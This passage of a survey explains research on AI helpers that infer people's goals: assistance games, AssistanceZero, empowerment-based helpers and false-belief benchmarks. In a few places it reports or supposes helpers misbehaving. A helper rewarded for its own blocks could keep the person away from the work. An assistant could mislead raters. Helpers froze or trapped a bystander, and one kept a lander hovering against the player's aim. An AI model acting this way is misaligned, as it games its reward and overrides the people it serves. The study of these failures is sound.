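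Researchers can avoid this by choosing a human model, which gives the probability of each of the person's actions for any state and goal, and keeping it fixed while the helper trains. The person's responses to the helper then become random events in the environment. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best helper for a fixed human model is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker and a hidden goal. Fern and colleagues had already made this simplification in their hidden-goal model.

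The simulated person can still react to the helper, for example by not fetching a plate that is already on the table. But they never change how they work because the helper has become better at inferring what they want. Training therefore produces the best helper for one type of person, and the two may perform worse together than the best possible pair. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets both players keep learning, but in each round of its game the person acts only once and the helper responds once.

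The problem remains hard even with a single decision-maker. The post *human ai collaboration* calls assistance games "extremely intractable to solve", because a neural network learning by trial and error has to work out what the person wants while also learning to coordinate with them. The post proposes giving the helper the true reward and studying coordination alone. AssistanceZero, a method Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, keeps both parts of the problem.

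### A building game with a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero in a game based on Minecraft, in which players build with cubic blocks. The person has the blueprint of a house, and the helper does not. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, including air. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, but only a small share are valid at any moment.

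An action that brings the world one block closer to the blueprint earns a point, no matter who performs it, and an action that moves the world one block further away loses a point. The houses come from an existing dataset, with different houses for training and testing.

The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier research on assistance games had used fewer than 20, and NOPA's household tasks have 661. The helper can do some jobs with little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs much more specific knowledge to add the final decorations.

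### Why the first helpers did almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO easily learned to build the houses when the blueprint was visible, but the PPO helper contributed 0.0% of the house when it was hidden.

The scoring explains much of this failure. If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the helper gains points only if *p* is above one half. Early in training, the helper chooses blocks and positions almost at random, so nearly all its placements are wrong and lose points, while doing nothing loses none. It therefore learns mainly to stop building, and then has little chance to discover when building would raise its score.

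The reward is also very noisy. It depends partly on the person's actions, which the helper can influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both to predict the house and to act on the prediction.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several changes to PPO. Surprisingly, removing the network's memory raised the helper's share of the house to 2.2%. Rewarding the helper only for its own actions raised the share to 3.5%, and adding a training term that encouraged it to place correct blocks raised it to 7.2%.

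Rewarding only the helper's own actions reduces the noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous. With a shared reward, a correctly placed block earns one point whoever places it. If only the helper's own blocks count, the helper loses a possible point every time the person places one, so it could earn more by keeping the person away from the wall and building it alone. The researchers describe this as a risk of the reward and don't report that their helper did it. The shared reward in Watch-And-Help avoids this problem.

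### Predicting first, then searching

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants and will do from choosing how to help. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because the rules of chess determine the next position and the winner. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the helper cannot see. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two outputs that AlphaZero's lacks, one that predicts the goal and one that predicts the person's next action.

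| Output | What it estimates | What it should match in training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which of the helper's actions look promising | The actions that the tree search favoured |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position | The true blueprint |
| Person's action | What the person will do next | What the simulated person did |

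The network's input is the history of states and actions so far. To choose an action, the program runs many simulations, each with these steps:

1. It picks the helper action *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*a*) + *c* *π*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)). *Q* is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, *π* is its probability in the policy output, *N*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries. The constant *c* sets how much the search favours promising actions that it has rarely tried.
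2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. The network then evaluates this history, and the program adds it.
5. It uses the rewards along the path and the estimated value of the final history to update *Q* for every helper action on the path.

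The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the helper is to take it.

Suppose the network gives one position a probability of 0.7 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.1 for air (these numbers are invented). The estimated average reward is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for placing wood there and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for placing glass. The program needs only ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, rather than a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, and it uses only one position's ten to judge a single block. However, separate probabilities can't represent connections between positions, such as the fact that the walls are either all three blocks high or all four. The helper can account for such connections only as the person's later actions change its predictions.

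The network also updates its goal prediction after each simulated action by the person, so the search can account for the helper knowing more later. Unlike the averaging rule that Fern and colleagues used, the search can assign value to waiting when the person's next move is likely to be informative.

During training, the helper plays episodes with the simulated person, the program adjusts the network's four outputs, and the helper plays again with the improved network. Training uses the true blueprint, so the network can learn from a correct answer for every position in the house, whereas PPO has only a noisy score. The goal output tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the network's earlier predictions.

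The helpers were tested over 1,000 episodes in houses that had not appeared in training. The simulated person was a program that imitated recorded players.

| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

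With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 21% fewer actions and more of the house got built. The helper built 27% of the house, and subtracting that from the total leaves 53% for the person, down from about 71% without the helper. So roughly two thirds of the helper's work replaced work the person would otherwise have done, and the rest was extra. The action count includes only placing and breaking blocks, so it isn't comparable with the speedups in the household tests, which count every step.

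Turning off the search during the test made no difference. The policy output had evidently learned from the search during training, so the finished helper can act without it and use much less computation.

The helper also learned to infer the person's goal from corrections. In one example, it builds the walls of a house too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the helper infers the right height and breaks the others. The helper in Watch-And-Help, whose goal was fixed in advance, would have put the block back.

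### Choosing the simulated person

A helper that has practised with an unrealistic partner may misread a real one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options while still learning which is best. A helper with a correct model of the person improved the results for all four imperfect ways of learning that the researchers tested. A helper that assumed the person already knew the best option and missed it only through random slips could do worse than no helper at all, because it mistook the person's early experiments for settled preferences.

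Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the building game. Two were trained with PPO and AlphaZero to maximise the reward. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 episodes, nine played alone and nine with an experienced player helping. One learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes, and one from all 18. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model's probabilities and uses tree search to find actions that are both humanlike and good for the task.

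The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model predicted people's actions. Cross-entropy is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did. They also had each model build houses alone and compared its pace with people's. The table leaves out the imitation and piKL models that learned from only half of the recordings.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
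|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far faster than people but predicted people's actions badly. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, a score of 1.98 means the model typically gave the action the person took a probability of about 14%, and a score of 12.23 means about one in 200,000. A house can be built efficiently in many different orders, and a model that has settled on one gives almost no probability to the others.

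The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues think its small errors add up, because a misplaced block can lead to a situation the recordings don't cover, where another error is more likely. Adding planning brought the pace close to real people's and made the predictions only slightly worse.

They also found that imitation models with a memory predicted people better than models that used only the current state. A model with a memory can infer from the first few minutes whether it is imitating a skilled player or a beginner, and adjust its later predictions. Under the formal definition of their game, however, the current state and the goal are enough to predict the person.

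The researchers trained a separate helper with each of the eight models and tested it with the other seven. The helpers trained with piKL models did best overall, so they used the piKL model based on all 18 episodes for their remaining experiments.

The simulated person in the AssistanceZero and PPO test was the plain imitation model, which is why it completed only 70.8% of the house alone. Real people finished 95% in 20 minutes. They leave so little unfinished that the nine-point increase in completion is a poor guide to how much the helper would help them, and the reduction in actions is more relevant.

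### Helpers that learn by imitation

Developers can also train the helper itself by imitation, which is closer to how companies usually train language models. Laidlaw and colleagues had their imitation model of a person build houses in 10,000 episodes, then trained a network that could not see the blueprint to predict the model's actions. The resulting helper works like code completion in GitHub Copilot, carrying out the person's likely next action when it can predict that action with high confidence and otherwise doing nothing. They made a second helper by training this network further on the actions of the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded episodes.

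They tested both with the piKL model as the simulated person.

| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an experienced helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 27% of their actions, compared with about 2% for the imitation helpers. A helper that predicts the person's next action can at best do what they were about to do, while a better helper would work on a different part of the house.

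The comparison with the helper that imitates an expert is less conclusive. That helper learned from only nine episodes of expert help, so the result doesn't show how well imitation could work with thousands. AssistanceZero had also practised with the same human model that played the person in this test. But real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues want to train chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. Current methods often reward single replies that a human rater likes, so an assistant can score well by misleading the rater. In an assistance game the reward depends on the true goal, and an assistant that is unsure of the task has a reason to ask about it. But this works only if the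 simulated user behaves like real users, and the eight human models varied a lot in how closely they did so, even for stacking blocks.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Another approach avoids goal inference by making it easier for the person to reach whatever they might want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained helpers to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next. The empowerment of a state *s* is

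*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

Here *A* is a sequence of the person's actions and *S′* is the state at the end of it. *I* is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

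Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, doors B and C lead to different places, and door D leads to the same place as C. If we count only the room the person ends up in, they have one possible outcome when every door is shut, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B gives them two outcomes and 1 bit, and opening C as well gives them three outcomes and 1.58 bits. Opening A or D after that adds nothing. So the robot should open B and C, and it doesn't need to know where the person is going.

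Du and colleagues tested the helper on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square. The helper could move the blocks. They ran 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and 100 with the person in a corner.

| Helper | Success, centre | Steps, centre | Success, corner | Steps, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
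| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short and correct list of goals. When it failed, the helper had usually put a block on the goal square itself. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither of them ever moved on. The empowerment helper would have moved the block away because it restricted the person. (The step counts leave out failed trials, which flatters goal inference.)

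Counting reachable states is impractical in larger environments, so Du and colleagues also tried a rough substitute, the spread of final positions in a few random simulations. They used it to train a helper that shared control of a simulated moon lander with each of 20 players. The players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the helper was trained without the empowerment term. The helper had learned to keep the craft steady. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the helper kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a craft in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground.

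Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger environments by changing the measure. Their "effective empowerment" is based on what the person tends to do rather than everything they could do. If someone chooses at random between two corridors that lead to different rooms, their choice carries 1 bit of information about where they will end up. If the helper blocks one corridor so that both choices lead to the same room, the choice carries none. A neural network learns to predict future states with and without the person's action as an input, and the helper's reward is the difference between the two predictions.

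In three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, this helper scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 alongside a program that imitated human players. A helper that inferred the person's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The reward-inferring helper wasn't clearly better than the random one in any kitchen and was much worse in one, so the test doesn't show that empowerment would beat a good method of goal inference.

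Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward across their possible goals. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption doesn't fit a kitchen, where people want some arrangements far more often than others.

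### Limits of maximising options

An empowerment baseline did poorly in NOPA's tests, and Puig and colleagues concluded from this that effective help requires inferring the goal online. The result is good evidence that a household helper should pay attention to what the person is doing. But it doesn't directly test the methods of Du or Myers, because the baseline only looked for the most common subgoal among random goals and did not calculate mutual information.

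Those methods would probably struggle in NOPA's flat too. They worked well when the person was trapped or had poor control, as in the grid and the moon lander. Someone setting a table can already reach every outcome they might want, and the helper's job is to help them reach one of those outcomes faster.

Many goals also require giving up options, as landing the craft does. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday. A helper that maximised the family's options might work against their decision to have a child. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) limits this problem by having a language model complete only the obvious parts of a task. It uses the model's uncertainty to detect the next real decision, which it leaves to the person.

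Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a small grid with movable boxes. The helper trained to assist only the person, while the bystander pursued their own goals. For each set of abilities, the researchers counted in how many of 100 layouts the bystander had less empowerment than when the helper acted at random.

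| What the helper could do | Helper maximised the person's empowerment | Helper inferred the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By the paper's definition, any decrease counts, so a helper that affected the bystander only by chance would score around 50%. Most of these figures are not far from that. The exception is the goal-inferring helper that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the person's goal and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment helper had less reason to do this because it was already designed to treat the bystander's movements as random.

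Goal inference did worse than empowerment in all four rows, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. The empowerment helpers also caused harm in some layouts. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the person.

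In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a helper to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original helper had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the person it was meant to help reached significantly fewer goals.

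## Deciding whether the person needs help now

A helper that has inferred the goal still has to decide whether to step in. When one goal passes a probability threshold, the helper can be fairly sure what the person wants, but not whether they need help. Someone who plainly wants coffee may be able to make it alone, may be looking in the wrong cupboard, or may have found the coffee on a shelf they can't reach. They may also be carrying a full kettle across the room just as the robot arrives with a cup. Researchers have mostly studied these situations in separate tests.

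### False beliefs

Suppose someone leaves an apple on the kitchen table and goes out, and a flatmate then puts it in the fridge. The person now has a false belief, because they think the apple is on the table and it isn't. If they come back wanting the apple, they will go to the table, find nothing and start searching. A helper that was in the kitchen all along can save them the search. (A helper can also cause false beliefs by moving things unseen, as in Watch-And-Help.)

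To help in such cases, a program has to record both where the apple is and where the person thinks it is. Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, used a formal logic of belief called KD45ₙ, in which a person's beliefs must be consistent with each other but need not be true. The robot can therefore record that the apple is in the fridge and that the person believes it is on the table. Reasoning about beliefs within beliefs can take a lot of computation, so Shvo and colleagues restricted the robot to simple statements of this kind, which it updates after each action. To resolve discrepancies between beliefs, an algorithm then gives an ordinary planner a modified goal, and the planner computes the robot's actions.

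Nguyen and colleagues' helper learns by trial and error instead of using logic. They based its task on active helping, an indirect test of false-belief understanding from developmental psychology in which a child has to help someone who is mistaken about the situation. In their version, a simulated person can be wrong about the position of a door. The helper observes the full environment and can also receive a neural network's predictions of the person's goal, intention and next action. These predictions don't include the person's beliefs, so the helper has to learn how a false belief affects them.

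### From a video to a helpful action

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can work out how to help someone they have watched. The benchmark has 590 scenes in simulated homes, 390 where someone has a false belief and 200 where someone has an unstated goal. For example, a person who puts a carrot on a cutting board and then looks around probably needs a knife.

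In a typical false-belief scene, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around looking for it. Her search shows that she wants the apple now, so the robot should take it out of the fridge and bring it to her. If the camera didn't record where the apple went, the robot should tell her that it has moved. Earlier tests usually stopped before Alice returned and asked multiple-choice questions about her beliefs.

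GPT-4o wrote the stories. Five trained annotators removed the implausible ones and labelled each remaining scene with the beliefs involved, the robot's decision and its actions. One score is the share of the labelled actions that appear in the answer.

| Who answered | Labelled actions matched |
|---|---|
| Nine trained human participants | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on MindPower | 15.4% |
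| GPT-4o | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 0.2% |

People scored only 26.3%, although they could presumably see that Alice wanted the apple. They probably often described reasonable help but used different steps from the annotators. The score therefore reflects agreement with the labels more than how often the help would have worked. It also favours the trained model, which had learned the annotators' format from four fifths of the scenes. Three other models scored zero, mainly because they answered with actions the robot cannot carry out, such as "scan" or "identify".

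Some of the errors were clearly misunderstandings. The models often guessed from the type of room, predicting that someone in a kitchen wanted to clean the kitchenware when the person was looking for something someone else had taken. In a scene where a man in a wheelchair was trying to reach a cup, GPT-4o answered that he wanted to open the fridge. GPT-4o matched 2.9% of the labelled actions when it had to write out the beliefs, desires and intentions first, 0.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 0.8% with neither.

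### Waiting until the belief gets in the way

In MindPower, the model watches a complete video and answers once, so it never has to choose when to act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) moves the same two kinds of task into a running simulation, where the helper has to observe, decide and act as events unfold. If someone has a false belief, the helper should stay idle until that belief blocks what the person is trying to do.

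For the apple, with an invented cup of tea added, this would mean:

| What happens | Where the apple is | Where Alice thinks it is | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the apple on the table | Table | Table | Nothing |
| Alice leaves, and David puts the apple in the fridge | Fridge | Table | Nothing |
| Alice comes back and makes tea | Fridge | Table | Nothing |
| Alice searches the table for the apple | Fridge | Table | Fetch the apple |

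Alice's belief is false from the second row on, but it only causes her trouble in the last. MindHelper's rule always waits until the belief causes trouble. This avoids handing her an apple she doesn't want, but by then she has already made a wasted trip to the table. A helper that acted when she set off could save her that trip, though it would more often be wrong about why she was going there. NOPA's planner would weigh the steps saved against the chance of being wrong.

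The paper's own helper, MindClaw, keeps a table with two parts. One part lists where each object is, and the other lists where each person believes each object to be. A component called the Trigger decides what the program should do next:

1. A model describes what has changed in the latest observation.
2. The Trigger updates the facts and, where necessary, what each person believes. When David moves the apple, the fact changes but Alice's belief does not.
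3. If the situation calls for it, the Trigger runs a reasoning model, which judges whether someone has a false belief or an unstated goal and whether this is blocking their task.
4. If it is, the Trigger runs another model to produce a small helpful action. Otherwise it stops, and the helper does nothing.

A language model compared successful and failed practice runs to find rules for the Trigger, such as when to record a new belief. The Trigger applies the most reliable rules directly and uses a language model for the remaining cases.

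Zhang and colleagues used three measures. The precise intervention rate is the share of episodes requiring help in which the helper stepped in during the allowed period. The precise silence rate is the share of episodes not requiring help in which the helper did nothing throughout. Task accuracy is the share of episodes in which the helper's actions completed the task. The researchers judged completion by watching the resulting videos.

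| Helper | Precise interventions | Precise silence | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

MindClaw's intervention rate was 36.63% according to the paper's abstract and 35.71% according to its detailed results. By either figure, it stepped in at the right time about three times as often as the best vision-language model used directly (12.05%). Its task accuracy was almost four times the best direct result of 3.80%. But it missed nearly two thirds of the occasions when someone needed help, and its task accuracy was much lower than its intervention rate, which suggests that it often chose the wrong actions even when the timing was right.

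The high silence rates are weak evidence of good judgment, because a model can achieve a high rate by never acting. OneThinker, a model trained to reason about videos, did not act in any episode. The researchers also average the intervention and silence rates, and a helper that never acts would score 50% on this average. GPT-5.4 scored 55% and MindClaw 68%.

Without the table of beliefs, MindClaw's task accuracy fell to zero, and the Trigger failed to call for an action in 76% of the cases that required one. Without the learned rules, task accuracy fell to 3.06%, mostly because the Trigger often did nothing when it should have recorded a belief. These results show that MindClaw depends heavily on its table, though a different design might not need one.

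The table also records only one location for each belief. After finding nothing on the table, Alice might well look in the fridge next and need no help. The program that controls the simulated person in Watch-And-Help could represent this second guess, because it keeps a probability for every possible location.

### Inferring what the person cannot do

A person may know where a glass is but be unable to reach it. If they ignore a glass on a high shelf, the helper can't tell whether they don't want it or can't get it. A failed attempt is more informative, because people rarely reach for things they don't want. The helper therefore needs to infer goals and abilities together.

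*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's abilities with six numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers set how high the person can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The simulated person either has no limits or is limited in one of these ways, and has to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy a room.

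A neural network estimates the current goal and the six abilities from observations at five recent points in time. It learned from about 60,000 short recordings of simulated people with known goals and abilities, and reached 83.6% accuracy on goals. But in more than a third of the recordings, the person was out of view the whole time and the correct label was "none". If the test recordings had a similar mix, the 83.6% overstates how well the network recognizes goals.

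A second network learns by trial and error when to help. It earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone, for a net loss of 10. The penalty directs the helper to the bottleneck, the step the person can't get past. In one example, the person takes a potato to the microwave but can't open the door. A helper trained without the penalty opened the door and later switched the microwave off too. One trained with the penalty opened the door and left the rest to the person.

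The penalty only worked when Cao and colleagues introduced it late in training.

| Helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.1% |
| Penalty added after basic training | 48.3% |
| Same training, no penalty | 48.8% |
| Planner given the true goal | 59.3% |

A helper that faces the penalty from the start probably learns to hold back, as the first helpers in Laidlaw's building game did.

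Adding the penalty later hardly changed how many tasks were completed, but it raised "helping necessity", a score for how much of the help was needed, from 45.5% to 49.8%. This improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers must have calculated the score differently from their formula. The formula gives every failed task a zero, so the score should never exceed the share of tasks completed, yet the 49.8% and several other helpers' scores do.

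The test also left out every combination of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, so it doesn't show whether the helper would hold back when help isn't needed. Cao and colleagues present the penalty as a way to respect people's feelings, such as self-esteem, but they chose the 30 points themselves, and testing with a simulated person can't show whether that is too much or too little.

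### Helping people with physical limits

CHAIC, a 2024 test by Du and colleagues, makes the person harder to observe than Smart Help does. Smart Help gives the program exact data about the objects and people it can observe, while the helper in CHAIC has only its own camera images and depth readings and has to follow the person around to learn what they want and what they find difficult.

The people to help include:

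- a child who can reach up to 1.5 metres;
- a wheelchair user who can reach from 0.25 to 1.5 metres and whose way furniture can block;
- someone walking a bicycle, who moves slowly and is looking after a child who may run away;
- a frail person with a sixth of normal strength.

A person can still succeed at something beyond their limits, but success becomes less likely the further beyond them it is. The helper therefore can't be certain from one success or failure what the person is able to do.

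Du and colleagues' main helper combines GPT-4 with a network that recognizes actions in video, including failed attempts to pick something up. This network was 86% accurate on separate test clips. GPT-4 chooses what to do based on a written list of the actions and their outcomes. Unlike Smart Help, the helper doesn't calculate a number for each ability.

The table shows the share of the wanted objects that the person and the helper delivered in six of the eight tasks.

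| Task | Person alone | Random helper | Fixed rules | GPT-4 with action recognition | Oracle helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical limits | 53% | 52% | 64% | 65% | 77% |
| Objects in high places | 30% | 27% | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| High destination | 28% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 61% |
| Obstacles between rooms | 7% | 21% | 44% | 42% | 60% |
| Shopping with a bicycle | 37% | 39% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
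| Moving furniture | 17% | 48% | 65% | 69% | 76% |

The fixed-rules helper doesn't infer what the person wants and picks at random from the available objects, but it came within four percentage points of the GPT-4 helper in every task shown except shopping. Each task had only 12 test episodes, and the standard errors were mostly between two and five points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from having another able-bodied worker. When moving furniture, for instance, even a random helper was very useful because two characters can lift a heavy piece together.

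In every indoor task, fewer than half of the objects the GPT-4 helper delivered were ones the person wanted, compared with 82% to 91% for the oracle helper. When obstacles trapped the wheelchair user, the best help was to clear the way first so that both could work, but the language-model helpers, including GPT-4, often went to fetch objects instead.

Du and colleagues also tried Smart Help's method in CHAIC. With this helper, the pair delivered less than the person did alone in five of the eight tasks. Du and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning from camera images and partly to the slow simulator, which took a day to produce 10,000 steps of experience for one task. Smart Help's results may therefore depend on the exact data its own simulator provides.

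### Fitting help around the person's steps

Useful help can come at a bad moment. In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Yuedi Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that interruptions demand attention and that people need time to get back into a task afterwards. In their benchmark, NIABench, the robot may never interrupt the person or make them change their plan. It has to find things it can do alongside them.

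Each episode lists the person's steps in order. For example, to prepare a tomato, they find it, take it to the sink, wash it, take it to the counter, fetch a knife and cut it. The robot could bring the knife to the counter while they are at the sink. It has to choose an action and the step at which to carry it out, or choose to do nothing.

The paper's method, NiaRR, first uses a language network to convert every step and every possible robot action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then keeps the 20 most relevant actions. A second network scores each combination of step and action, taking the whole sequence into account, and the robot carries out the combination with the highest score.

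A language model generated the 2,000 training episodes, and three trained researchers in human-robot interaction checked them and labelled the right moments to help. Two of them worked independently on each episode. They found one such moment in 75% of the episodes, two in 20% and none in 5%. The test used seven other tasks, such as making toast and getting ready for bed.

| Helper | Steps saved per task | Tasks completed | Choices matching the label |
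|---|---|---|---|
| NiaRR | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4, best prompting method | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |

The steps are small simulator actions, and one item in the person's list can involve many of them. In the tomato task, choosing the action and the moment together saved 29 steps, while choosing the action first and the moment separately saved 19. Timing matters because bringing a knife, for example, is only useful before the person goes to get one.

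In NIABench, the helper's input includes everything the person is going to do, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to predict the later steps. The scores also don't measure interruption directly, because the simulated person follows a script and a separate rule in the control program keeps the robot out of their way. NIABench is therefore a good test of whether a model can fit help into a known plan, but it can't show whether someone would find the robot distracting.

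### Thinking only after something changes

A robot that doesn't know the person's plan in advance has to decide when to reconsider what they need. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm reasons about how to help only after the person changes something on the table. A depth camera monitors the height of everything on the surface. When the person moves an object, the program waits until the scene is still again, then gives a vision-language model one image from before the change and one from after. The model decides whether the arm should wait or pick something up, and where to put it. If the model's reasoning keeps switching between objects, the robot asks the person to choose.

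The researchers tested the robot on 120 events in three tasks. In one, the person adds a numbered block to a sum and the robot completes it. In another, the person sorts fruit and vegetables onto two mats and the robot places the last item. In the third, the person puts down a peeler and the robot moves the potato onto the cutting board. The researchers designed each scene to have exactly one correct response, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether it was a good moment to help.

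| Version | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|
| Reasons after each completed change | 95.0% |
| Also receives an exact instruction | 95.8% |
| Also receives a vague instruction | 90.8% |
| Has no image from before the change | 84.2% |
| Reasons every second | 31.7% |
| Reasons every two seconds | 27.5% |

(A response counts as appropriate if the robot did the right thing unaided or asked a question that led to it.)

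Reasoning at fixed intervals did badly because the images often showed the person mid-movement, and the resulting plan was out of date by the time the robot carried it out. Waiting for a completed change avoids this, but the robot still isn't fast, since planning typically took about nine seconds.

Liu and colleagues also ran 150 trials in which it was less clear that the robot should act. In 60 of them, no available object was right, for example because no block would complete the sum. When the robot wasn't told the task, it correctly did nothing in 76.7% of these trials, compared with 50.0% when it was given an exact instruction and 60.0% when it was given a vague one. Being told the task apparently made the model more likely to act. The design may also encourage unwanted action, because the program commits to picking up an object once the model's reasoning has settled on it three times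 in a row.

This kind of trigger would miss some of the people who most need help. When Alice wanders around looking for her apple, she isn't moving anything, so the program would detect no change and never check whether she needs help. To detect cases like hers, a robot also has to monitor the person's behaviour.

### Remembering a person's routine

Sometimes even a clear view of the person and the table doesn't show what help the person needs, if any. An empty bowl on a desk may mean that someone is about to have breakfast or that they have just finished. One person who sets out a mug may want coffee, while another may want hot water for tea. Knowing the person's habits would help the robot distinguish these cases.

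Patel and Chernova (2023), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, trained a neural network on how objects move around a home during everyday routines, so that a robot could put things where the person would soon need them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, object that such methods usually need a lot of recorded data. They instead store the routine as text that a vision-language model can read. Another run of the same model can rewrite the text overnight.

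The memory divides the routine into phases. For each phase, it lists the cues the robot should respond to, what it should do for each cue, and which events start the next phase. While the person is preparing breakfast, sitting down with an empty bowl is a cue to bring the cereal. Picking up a spoon starts the eating phase. After that phase, an empty bowl is a cue to clear it away. Every second, the model processes this memory along with recent images and either names a task or does nothing. At the end of the day, it reviews the video and any feedback from the person and revises the memory, which takes about a minute.

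The researchers tested this on five days of a morning routine at a desk. The robot had six jobs: bringing cereal and milk, putting each away, clearing the bowl and throwing out a used wipe. They recorded the routine on video and labelled each second with the job the robot should do then, if any. On the first day, the model took about five seconds on average to name a job after it became appropriate. By the fifth day, it took about one second. When the memory was a plain list of cues without phases, the improvement stopped early.

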